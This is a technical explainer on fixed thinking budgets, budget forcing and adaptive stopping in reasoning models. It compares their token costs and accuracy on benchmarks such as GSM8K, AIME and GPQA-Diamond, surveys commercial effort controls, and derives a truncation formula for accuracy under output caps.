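# Fixed thinking budgets and adaptive stopping in reasoning models: accuracy and token costs

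## How reasoning models spend tokens before they answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach popular in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, soon reached similar performance. The chain helps these models solve hard problems in mathematics and science, but whoever runs the model pays for every token in it, and the user waits while the model writes.

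The two main ways to shorten the reasoning are a fixed budget, which sets the same length limit for every question, and adaptive stopping, in which software monitors the reasoning and ends it once the answer looks final. Either can cut off a model that was about to get the question right, so methods are best compared by how many tokens they save for a given loss of accuracy.

### Tokens and the two phases of a reply

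Language models read and write text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

A reasoning model writes its output in two phases. In the thinking phase, it produces a reasoning trace, where it tries out steps, checks them and sometimes starts again. The tokens in this trace are called thinking tokens. The model ends the trace with an end-of-thinking marker, a special token that many open models print as a closing "think" tag. It then writes its reply in the answer phase.

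Commercial services often hide the thinking phase. OpenAI does not show customers the thinking tokens but bills them as output, so a one-line reply can cost as much as several pages of text. In its developer guide, OpenAI says a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and reply together.

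### The benchmarks

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to study the effect of reasoning length. GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic word problems. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, from easy to hard. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. On all three benchmarks, the model has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from a list.

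The rest are multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects from law to engineering, with up to ten options. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored only 69.7%, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025). Blind guessing gets about a quarter of GPQA-Diamond right but almost nothing on the AIME, so low scores on the two are not directly comparable.

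### Longer reasoning and average accuracy

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training, and test-time scaling means using more of it to get better results. Muennighoff and colleagues demonstrated this with s1-32B, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems when it stopped on its own, and 57% when they blocked its attempts to stop and inserted the word "Wait" instead. The gain is two problems out of 30, so the exact size of the effect is unreliable.

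In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-32B fixed budgets of 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Most of the gain came by 4,000 tokens. The drop at the end amounts to less than one problem out of 60, so on its own it is weak evidence that more thinking hurts. But *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, where accuracy peaks near 15,000 tokens and then falls.

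Averaged over many questions, accuracy rises steeply at first as the model reasons longer, then levels off or dips. On a single question, the model may find the right answer almost at once or only after several thousand tokens.

### Natural length

The natural length of a question is the number of thinking tokens a model would write on it if nothing stopped it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, recorded it for four open-weight models. Two are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the other two, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, on the output of its R1 model. The table gives the mean number of thinking tokens per question.

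| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,459 | 932 | 189 | 153 |
| MATH-500 | 4,309 | 3,575 | 2,767 | 2,482 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3,062 | 2,106 | 2,794 | 3,171 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6,809 | 4,943 | not run | not run |

Qwen3-8B writes an average of 6,809 tokens, or about 5,000 words, to answer one multiple-choice question from GPQA-Diamond. That is nearly five times as much as it writes on a GSM8K question. The larger Qwen3 model writes less than the smaller one on every benchmark. These means slightly understate the natural lengths because Dong and colleagues cut off traces at 8,192 tokens on GSM8K, 12,288 on MMLU-Pro and 16,384 on the other two benchmarks, but at most 4.4% of traces reached the limit for any model on any benchmark.

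The two R1 models have very short traces on GSM8K mostly because they close the trace early and then work out the solution in the visible reply, not because they are more efficient. When Dong and colleagues asked for only the answer straight after the trace, accuracy was 6 points lower than in the model's own reply for R1-Qwen-7B and 13 points lower for R1-Llama-8B. The end-of-thinking marker does not always cleanly separate working from answering, and a limit on thinking tokens does not restrict any working after the marker.

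Averages also hide a long tail of slow replies. In a test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro with full reasoning, half of the replies arrived within about 31 seconds, but the slowest tenth took at least 139 seconds. Mean response time closely followed the number of generated tokens in that set-up, so most of this variation probably comes from differences in reply length.

The natural length of a model's reasoning can also vary between attempts at the same question. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, traced part of this difference to the first token. The three R1-derived models they studied usually open their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and on GSM8K the traces that open with "Okay" or "Alright" run much longer. To test whether the opening word itself was responsible, they changed the first token of such traces to "To", kept tokens 2 to 200 unchanged, and let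 the model continue. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the remaining reasoning shrank from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. These are small models on easy problems, but natural length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question requires if changing one word can cut it by two thirds.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation means ending a reasoning trace before its natural length, and what the user gets depends on the kind of limit. A hard cap stops generation once thinking and reply together reach a set number of tokens. OpenAI offers such a cap. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, the response has the status "incomplete" and may contain no visible text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning.

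A fixed budget limits only thinking tokens. When a trace reaches the limit, the serving software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the model must immediately give a forced answer based on what it has worked out so far. The budget does not affect questions whose natural length is below it. The same budget can be too large for one model and benchmark and too small for another. In the table above, 512 tokens is more than three times the mean trace of R1-Llama-8B on GSM8K but less than a tenth of the mean trace of Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond.

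Adaptive stopping lets the length of the reasoning vary by question. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the software tracks a confidence signal as the trace grows and stops the reasoning when the signal crosses a threshold. Questions that take longer to reach the threshold therefore receive more tokens. The signal often comes from a probe. At a chosen point in the trace, called a checkpoint, the software copies the reasoning so far, adds the end-of-thinking marker to the copy and prompts the model for a short provisional answer. The original trace is unchanged, and the model continues it if the stopping rule is not met.

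A model can also adapt its own reasoning length without a stopping rule. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether and how much to think, and the developer can steer this with an effort level. Such training and settings change the natural length of the reasoning trace, whereas fixed budgets and adaptive stopping act on the trace from outside.

### One question, worked through

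Dong and colleagues give a full record of Qwen3-32B answering one GSM8K-style question. It says that the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asks how old Allen will be in 10 years. Allen is now 162 × 11/18 = 99, so the correct answer is 109. When allowed to finish, the model wrote 1,060 thinking tokens. Each probe along the way took four or five tokens.

| Thinking tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
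|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

With a fixed budget of 256 tokens, the model gives the wrong answer, 112, though it would have reached the right one if it had kept reasoning. A budget of 384 also gives a wrong answer. With a budget of 512, it correctly answers 109 and uses 517 tokens, including the forced answer, compared with 1,065 for the full reasoning and answer. The second half of the full reasoning only confirmed a result the model already had. But nobody could have known from the question that 512 tokens would be enough, and the next question may need 3,000.

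A simple adaptive rule is to probe the model at each checkpoint and stop as soon as two consecutive answers agree. Here the probes at 0 and 128 tokens both return 99, so the rule stops at 128 tokens with the wrong answer. 99 is Allen's age today, which the model gets by working out the ratio correctly but leaving out the last step. A model that answers after little or no reasoning can leave out the same step twice, so its answers can agree and still be wrong.

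Small changes to the rule alter the outcome. If the first probe comes at 128 tokens instead of 0, the early pair of 99s does not occur, and the rule stops at 768 tokens with 109, saving about a quarter of the tokens. If the rule keeps the probe at 0 but requires three equal answers in a row, it also returns 109, but only at 1,024 tokens. Including its seven probes, it then uses eight or nine fewer tokens than full reasoning.

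## Ways to enforce a fixed thinking budget

Operators can enforce a budget by intervening in the text while a reasoning model generates it, which guarantees the length of the reasoning. They can also ask the model to keep its reasoning to a certain length, but this only influences the length. Whether the user gets an answer at the limit depends on what the software does when the tokens run out.

### Hard caps on total output

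The simplest control is a hard cap on the total tokens for thinking and reply, which guarantees a maximum cost. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* gives `max_tokens` as the setting, and OpenAI uses `max_output_tokens`. Neither cap warns the model that the limit is near, so the model reasons at its usual pace and may be cut off in the middle of a calculation, before it gives an answer.

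In a post on the user forum of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running models, developers describe using Qwen3.5-9B to extract structured data from images of documents. On dense pages, the model fell into long reasoning loops and reached its output token cap before it wrote any of the reply. Closing the reasoning shortly before the cap and prompting for an answer avoids this. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), that change raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on AIME problems from 0.6% to 9.4% under the same total cap of 4,216 tokens.

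### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing with the s1-32B model in January 2025. To enforce a maximum, the software ends the reasoning trace at the limit and may add "Final Answer:" to prompt an answer. To enforce a minimum, it blocks the end-of-thinking marker whenever the model would generate it and usually appends "Wait". The model predicts each token from the text so far, so it continues from the inserted text as if it had generated it. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. The software inserted "Wait", and the model reread the question, recounted and found three.

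"s1: Simple test-time scaling" aims to show how little training a reasoning model needs. The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and a solution for each one. They removed faulty entries and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. They then drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

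| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before the training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, stopping on its own | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from training. Budget forcing added two correct answers on AIME, two on MATH-500 and six on GPQA-Diamond.

Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end-of-thinking marker two, four and six times per question, and AIME accuracy levelled off at six, when traces averaged about 7,300 tokens. Blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The inserted word also matters, though the evidence for "Wait" in particular is thin. With two blocked stops, "Wait" gave 53.3% on the AIME, one problem more than "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which left the score at 50.0%. All three words gave the same result on GPQA-Diamond.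 Blocking the marker without inserting a word reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%.

A maximum can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a limit of around 30,000 thinking tokens slightly improved scores, because it forced a model stuck in a loop to give its best guess.

### Later tests of "Wait"

The s1 experiments, from early 2025, are a starting point. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained their model to imitate worked examples, and they left open whether forcing would do more for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Several later studies tested R1-distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning.

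Forcing models to keep reasoning has had mixed results. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), whenever an R1-distilled model tried to finish, the software removed the ending, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to 20 times. The output grew longer, but accuracy was almost always lower than in a single ordinary run. The paper's explanation is that these models already check their work and backtrack, so adding "Wait" makes them reopen settled steps and drift to a wrong answer. The researchers had little reason to tune budget forcing, because they used it as a baseline for a competing method. But *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found no clear benefit. Forcing DeepSeek's 14B model to continue until it reached the budget or a high level of certainty left its accuracy about the same, and the 70B model sometimes did worse.

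Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, looked for a better signal than "Wait". They added a new token to the vocabulary of three R1-distilled models and used reinforcement learning to adjust only the vector that represents it. The table shows accuracy when the software replaced the end-of-thinking marker up to three times, with a limit of 9,216 tokens. The GSM8K figures are for a revised version of the benchmark.

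| Model | Benchmark | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

"Wait" helps on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and the learned token helps more. On the AIME, only R1-Llama-8B clearly improves. This is probably because the two larger models write fewer than 200 thinking tokens on a typical GSM8K question, as Dong and colleagues measured, so forcing them to continue makes them do work they would otherwise skip. On AIME problems the traces are already long. *The Markovian Thinker* may also have found losses with similar models because it allowed 20 forced continuations, while Ringel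 and colleagues allowed at most three.

Some of the learned token's apparent gain came from formatting. Its training rewarded answers in the expected format as well as correct ones. When Ringel and colleagues scored R1-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K with a strict pattern-matching program, the token seemed to add 15 points. The gain fell to under 6 points when a second language model also judged the answers the program could not parse.

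*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes the opposite method, which prevents the model from writing "Wait" and similar words to shorten the trace without losing accuracy. Its test models include QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that extra compute improved accuracy more when they sampled several responses and took the most common one, or had the model review its own answer, than when they raised the thinking budget.

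### Enforcing the budget in the decoder

The decoder is the part of the serving software that chooses each next token. At every step the model gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a score, z(i), and the decoder turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

To enforce a budget, the decoder counts the thinking tokens. When the count reaches the budget, it sets the score of every token except the end-of-thinking marker to minus infinity. This reduces their probabilities to zero, so the decoder has to choose the marker. It then lifts the restriction so the model can write its reply. To enforce a minimum, the decoder keeps the marker's score at minus infinity until the count reaches the minimum.

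An engine without this feature can get the same result by generating in two steps. In Qwen's documented recipe, the software first generates tokens up to the budget. If the model has not finished thinking by then, the software appends a prompt telling it to stop and answer, and then generates the rest. According to the documentation, each model needs its own version of this recipe.

A thinking budget setting can fail without raising an error. vLLM 0.18.0 had no standard field for a thinking budget, and it ignored the value when the developers with the looping document model passed it another way. Counting the thinking tokens in the output is the only sure check that a limit works.

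Implementations also differ in what they insert after the marker. If they insert nothing, the model can keep reasoning in the visible reply. To prevent this, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, modified vLLM to add the heading "Final Answer" after the marker and allow only 50 more tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) instead counts every output token towards the budget. At the limit, the software inserts "Final Answer:", adding the end-of-thinking marker first if the model is still thinking.

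That paper also tests what amounts to a budget of zero. The software fills the thinking phase with a single sentence saying that thinking is over, and the model goes straight to its reply. For a given number of tokens, this gave better accuracy than normal thinking with budget forcing. However, the model still reasons in its reply by writing a worked solution, so the test doesn't show how it performs without reasoning.

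The decoder acts only at the limit, so the budget does not affect the tokens before it. With the same random seed, the model writes the same first 512 tokens whether its budget is 512 or 4,096. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses this property, which lets researchers generate one long trace, end the thinking at different points in copies of it, and read off the answer for each budget. The drawback is that the model is not told the limit, so it cannot plan for it. A model told it had 512 tokens might choose a shorter method or skip a second check.

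### Stating a length in the prompt

One way to let the model plan is to tell it how long it may think. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on the 2024 AIME by stating a maximum number of tokens, stating a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, or asking the model to think for a short or long time. They measured control as the share of test runs in which the model's thinking stayed within the intended limits.

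| Method | Control | Best AIME 2024 accuracy | Effect of more tokens on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% | Rose |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% | Fell |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus budget forcing | 100% | 40.0% | Rose |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% | Rose slightly |
| Request for short or long thinking | 50% | 36.7% | Rose |

The token limit failed because the model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after it was trained to do so. The step limit hardly changed the total length because the model wrote longer steps when it had few and shorter steps when it had many. Simply asking the model to think longer increased both thinking and accuracy, but that result is based on only two runs.

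Muennighoff and colleagues also tried sampling answers repeatedly until one was short enough. With a limit of 3,500 thinking tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per question. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, probably because the model tends to write short traces when it finds the right approach at once and long ones when it makes mistakes and backtracks. The accuracy of naturally short traces is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when software cuts long traces to the same length.

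Wen and colleagues gave the model a running count instead of a single instruction. Their system inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget to show how much remains. They trained small R1-distilled models to respond to these tokens, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for length as well as for correctness. For a reply of length L and a budget B, the length reward is

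max(1 − γ × ((B − L)/B)², 0), with γ = 1 if the reply fits the budget and γ = 16 if it does not.

A reply that falls a quarter short of the budget loses about 6% of the length reward, and one that overruns by a quarter loses all of it. After training with a budget of 6,000 tokens, the model finished within a 2,000-token budget only 47% of the time. Further training with budgets down to 2,000 raised this to 87%, but because some replies still overran, Wen and colleagues kept the decoder cut-off. The trained models scored about 4 points higher on average than the original models on MATH-500 and another contest benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, they gained about 1.5 points with a 2,000-token budget and nothing with a 10,000-token budget.

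*Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) describes a gentler method that guides the length of the reasoning as the model writes. Its worked examples include MATH-500 problems that the model solved within 1,000 tokens using budget guidance but got wrong with budget forcing at the same limit, though the researchers picked those examples to illustrate the method.

### Controls in commercial interfaces

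Commercial providers are moving away from token budgets. Anthropic has let developers set a number of thinking tokens, with a minimum of 1,024, but its *Extended thinking* describes this number as a target rather than a strict cap. Anthropic has deprecated the setting on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and models from version 4.7 onward reject any request that uses it. Some older models, such as Haiku 4.5, still support thinking only through this setting.

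Newer Claude models choose their own reasoning length instead, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Developers can set an effort level from "low" to "max", which Anthropic describes as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Effort applies to the whole response, including visible text and tool calls. It defaults to "high" in Fable 5.2 and "medium" in Opus 5.5, and adaptive thinking is always on in both. Developers can also write an instruction such as "Please think hard before responding", but Anthropic warns that the effect depends on the exact wording and recommends changing the effort level first.

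Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature with a countdown similar to BudgetThinker's, for long jobs in which the model calls tools over many steps. The model receives a running count of the tokens left for the whole job. The budget must be at least 20,000 tokens, and the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the job or stop early.

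OpenAI also controls reasoning through effort levels, which range from "none" to "max". Each model supports only some of these levels, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". At any level, the model spends fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

Google introduced token budgets with Gemini 2.5, and developers can set a budget of up to 32,768 thinking tokens on the Pro model. Google warns in its Gemini documentation that the model may overshoot or undershoot the budget, although Google Cloud describes the same setting as an upper limit. With Gemini 3, Google replaced the number with a thinking level (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). The lowest level, "minimal", does not guarantee that the model skips thinking. Gemini 3 models still accept the old budget for compatibility, but Google advises against using it, and a request that sets both controls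 returns an error.

Qwen still offers a fixed thinking budget. According to Qwen's *Thinking*, a model that reaches the limit stops thinking and answers immediately, and every thinking model from Qwen3 onward supports this, though not through every interface. Qwen now has effort levels too. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) sets the reasoning effort of Qwen3.8-27B with a line in the prompt.

| Provider | Control | Hard limit or hint | Availability |
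|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Total output cap | Hard limit | Current models |
| Anthropic | Thinking budget in tokens | Hint | Older models only |
| Anthropic | Effort level | Hint | Current models |
| OpenAI | Total output cap | Hard limit | Current models |
| OpenAI | Effort level | Hint | Current models |
| Google | Thinking budget in tokens | Hint, may overshoot | Gemini 2.5, discouraged on Gemini 3 |
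| Google | Thinking level | Hint | Gemini 3 series |
| Qwen | Thinking budget in tokens | Hard limit on thinking | Qwen3 and later |

Developers can set a strict limit only on total output with current Claude and GPT models. To strictly limit thinking alone, they generally need Qwen's service or a model they run on their own hardware.

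## Why accuracy collapses when the cap is low

Qwen3-8B answers about 93% of GSM8K questions correctly when its total output is capped at 2,048 tokens, but 18% when the cap is 256. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so under a hard cap a long trace can leave no tokens for the answer.

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and on harder benchmarks. They ran Qwen models under a range of caps, with thinking on and off. With thinking off, a Qwen model skips the reasoning trace and writes an ordinary worked solution, which takes about 150 tokens on GSM8K.

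### The truncation formula

Under a cap of b tokens, some traces finish and the cap cuts off the rest. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

Acc(b) = α_c · F(b) + α_t · (1 − F(b))

F(b) is the share of traces that finish within b tokens, α_c is the accuracy on questions whose traces finish, and α_t is the accuracy on the rest.

With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on GSM8K finish, and 99.0% of those lead to the right answer. Of the remaining 62.6%, only 31.8% do. The formula gives

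0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 37.0% + 19.9% = 56.9%.

With thinking off, the model scores 93.1% under the same cap and uses 152 tokens on average instead of 460.

A 256-token cap cuts off 98.6% of the traces. All the traces that finish are correct, as are 16.8% of those cut off, so overall accuracy is 0.014 × 100% + 0.986 × 16.8% = 18.0%. With thinking off, accuracy is 87.5%.

A reply cut off before it gives an answer can still be scored as correct, because the scoring program searches the text for an answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number, which is sometimes right. At 512 tokens, accuracy is 56.9% with this method but 37% if every cut-off reply counts as wrong. Nie and colleagues report under 6% for scoring without this method. Truncation alone cannot explain a figure that low, because 37% of the traces finished and nearly all of those were correct. The figure probably counts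 only replies that state a final answer in a set format, which 6.1% did.

The formula is useful because it splits accuracy into quantities an operator can measure separately. It is true by definition, so the match at 512 tokens is not evidence for it.

### Why the fall is steep

Accuracy drops sharply at low caps because F, the share of traces that finish, drops sharply. If α_c and α_t stay at their 512-token values, each 10-percentage-point drop in F lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. Many traces have similar lengths, so a small change in the cap can affect a large share of them. Half of Qwen3-8B's traces on GSM8K are shorter than about 540 tokens, and F rises from 1.4% at a cap of 256 tokens to 37.4% at 512 and 92.8% at 2,048.

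The cap at which accuracy drops depends on the set-up as well as the model. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 744 tokens per question under the 2,048-token cap, while Dong and colleagues recorded a mean trace of 1,459 tokens for the same model and benchmark. A cap that is high enough in one set-up can therefore be too low in another.

Harder questions need longer traces, so accuracy on them falls first as the cap is lowered. With a 2,048-token cap, Qwen3-8B solved 81.4% of the easiest problems (level 1) in MATH-500 and 21.6% of the hardest (level 5).

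### The crossover with non-thinking mode

The crossover budget, b*, is the cap at which thinking becomes as accurate as non-thinking mode. Setting the two accuracies equal and solving for F gives

F(b*) = (Acc_off − α_t) / (α_c − α_t),

where Acc_off is the accuracy with thinking off. If cut-off traces are almost never correct, this simplifies to Acc_off / α_c. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, that is 93.1 / 99.0, or 94%. Thinking only catches up once almost every trace finishes, because the model is already so good without it. It drew level at 2,048 tokens, and by then it was using about five times as many tokens for the same accuracy.

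The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy around the crossover. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the figures cover five of them that involve no mathematics, such as working out dates and tracking objects that people swap.

| Benchmark | Cap on total output | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
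| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 86.0% | 75.1% |

The crossover comes between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on BIG-Bench Hard, and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 range is approximate because the lead at 4,096 tokens is only 12 of 500 questions (2.4 points), and the same experiment can give results about 5 points apart on different GPUs.

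Above the crossover, the benefit of thinking depends on how much room for improvement a direct solution leaves. At 2,048 tokens, thinking was 30 points ahead on the date questions but still 3.7 points behind on questions about cause and effect.

### Larger models and longer traces

Nie and colleagues also tested two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. With thinking on and a 512-token cap, they scored 15.5% and 18.4% on GSM8K, compared with 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. With thinking off, all three scored between 93% and 96%. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's traces finished within 512 tokens. Even with a 4,096-token cap, that model scored lower with thinking on (87.5%) than with thinking off (98.0%).

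Trace length seems to explain Nie and colleagues' data better than model size, although they conclude that the penalty grows with size. Their 8B model is from the Qwen3 generation, and their 9B and 27B models are from Qwen3.5. The 9B model is barely larger than the 8B model, yet its median trace is almost twice as long (993 tokens), and its accuracy collapses as badly as the 27B model's. Size made little difference within the Qwen3 generation. In a smaller test on 120 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 60.0% at 512 tokens, slightly above the 8B model. This fits the shorter traces that Dong and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B.

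Small differences in solution length can also reverse the accuracy ranking of models without a separate thinking phase. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) tested 30 open models on GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, with a prompt to reason step by step and limits between 100 and 400 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-14B. The smaller model's solutions were about 14% shorter, so it finished more of them within the limit.

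### How well the formula predicts accuracy

Nie and colleagues tested mostly Qwen models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Most services instead sample tokens with some randomness. In a test with sampling on 200 GSM8K questions and a 256-token cap, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% with thinking on and 62.0% with thinking off. Both scores were lower than with greedy decoding, but the gap remained large. The only model from another developer, R1-Llama-8B, improved from 19.9% at 256 tokens to 59.6% at 512. It has no built-in switch to turn thinking off, so Nie and colleagues could not measure a crossover for it.

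α_c and α_t change with the cap, which is a more serious problem for prediction. Easy questions finish first, so the traces that finish under a low cap come from unusually easy questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B finished one of 500 traces within 1,024 tokens and got it right, so α_c was 100%. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of traces finished and α_c was 78.7%. The 99.0% on GSM8K therefore overstates how accurate the model would be if every trace finished.

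α_t also changes, because a longer partial trace is more likely to contain the answer. On MATH-500 it doubled from 17.8% to 36.5% between the same two caps. A prediction for 2,048 tokens that kept the 1,024-token value of α_t was about 12 points off. On BIG-Bench Hard, values measured at 512 tokens predicted accuracy to within 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. The formula works best with measurements taken close to the cap the operator plans to use.

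### Lost answers and unfinished reasoning

A cut-off trace can fail in two ways. The model may have already worked out the answer, or enough to produce it, but reached the cap before writing it down. Prompting the model to answer at the limit can recover this lost answer. Alternatively, the model may not have solved the problem yet. Prompting then produces only a guess, and the model needs either more tokens or a shorter route to the solution.

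Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested how well a model answers from a partial trace. They stopped Qwen3-14B at set points on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, closed the reasoning and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. If a trace had already finished, they used its normal answer.

| Thinking tokens allowed | 0 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | No limit |
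|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.4% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 76.8% |

In a control that replaced the partial trace with one of equal length from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, pooled over the stopping points. Partial traces therefore hold useful information about their own question. But the model gets half the questions right without any reasoning, so part of the accuracy of forced answers on a multiple-choice benchmark comes from knowledge the model already had.

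### Forced answers

*Budget Internalization* compares Qwen3.5-4B with and without forced answers under the same cap on total tokens. The software reserved 120 tokens for the answer on AIME problems and 16 on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a single letter. In the table, 4k means 4,096 thinking tokens, and larger limits are abbreviated the same way.

| Thinking limit | AIME, ordinary cap | AIME, forced answer | GPQA-Diamond, ordinary cap | GPQA-Diamond, forced answer |
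|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.6% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| 8k | 5.6% | 21.7% | 31.3% | 66.8% |
| 16k | 34.4% | 45.6% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| 32k | 65.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 77.3% |

With a 4k-token cap, forcing the model to answer when it reaches the cap adds 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 8.9 on the AIME. The cap cuts off nearly every trace on both benchmarks, so the difference comes from how well the model can answer from a partial trace. On GPQA-Diamond, forced answers bring the score to 60.3%, while random guessing on the cut-off questions would bring it to about 28%. The model scores about 78% with 64k tokens, so most of the accuracy lost under the ordinary cap comes from traces that end without an answer. On the AIME, it scores about 79% with the largest budget and 70 points less at 4k with forced answers, mostly because its reasoning is unfinished.

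As the limit rises, more traces finish and forced answers help less. At 32k on GPQA-Diamond, forcing was slightly worse than the ordinary cap.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit with much smaller budgets. They stopped each model 25 tokens before the limit, added "Time's Up!" and asked for the final answer. This beat a hard stop on GSM8K and MATH-500 until the budget was large enough for accuracy to level off. Their prompt also warned the models that they might be interrupted, which may have changed how they reasoned.

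Recovering unfinished reasoning without changing the model takes many more tokens. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) replays saved attempts by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 120 competition problems. The software could make several attempts at each problem until it had used about 4,000 tokens. With high-effort attempts, accuracy was 18.5% when the software stopped strictly at that point and 61.6% when it let the current attempt finish. The whole gain came from problems that had no answer under the strict stop. But average token use rose to 18,729, more than four times the cap.

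### A finishing cue inside the cap

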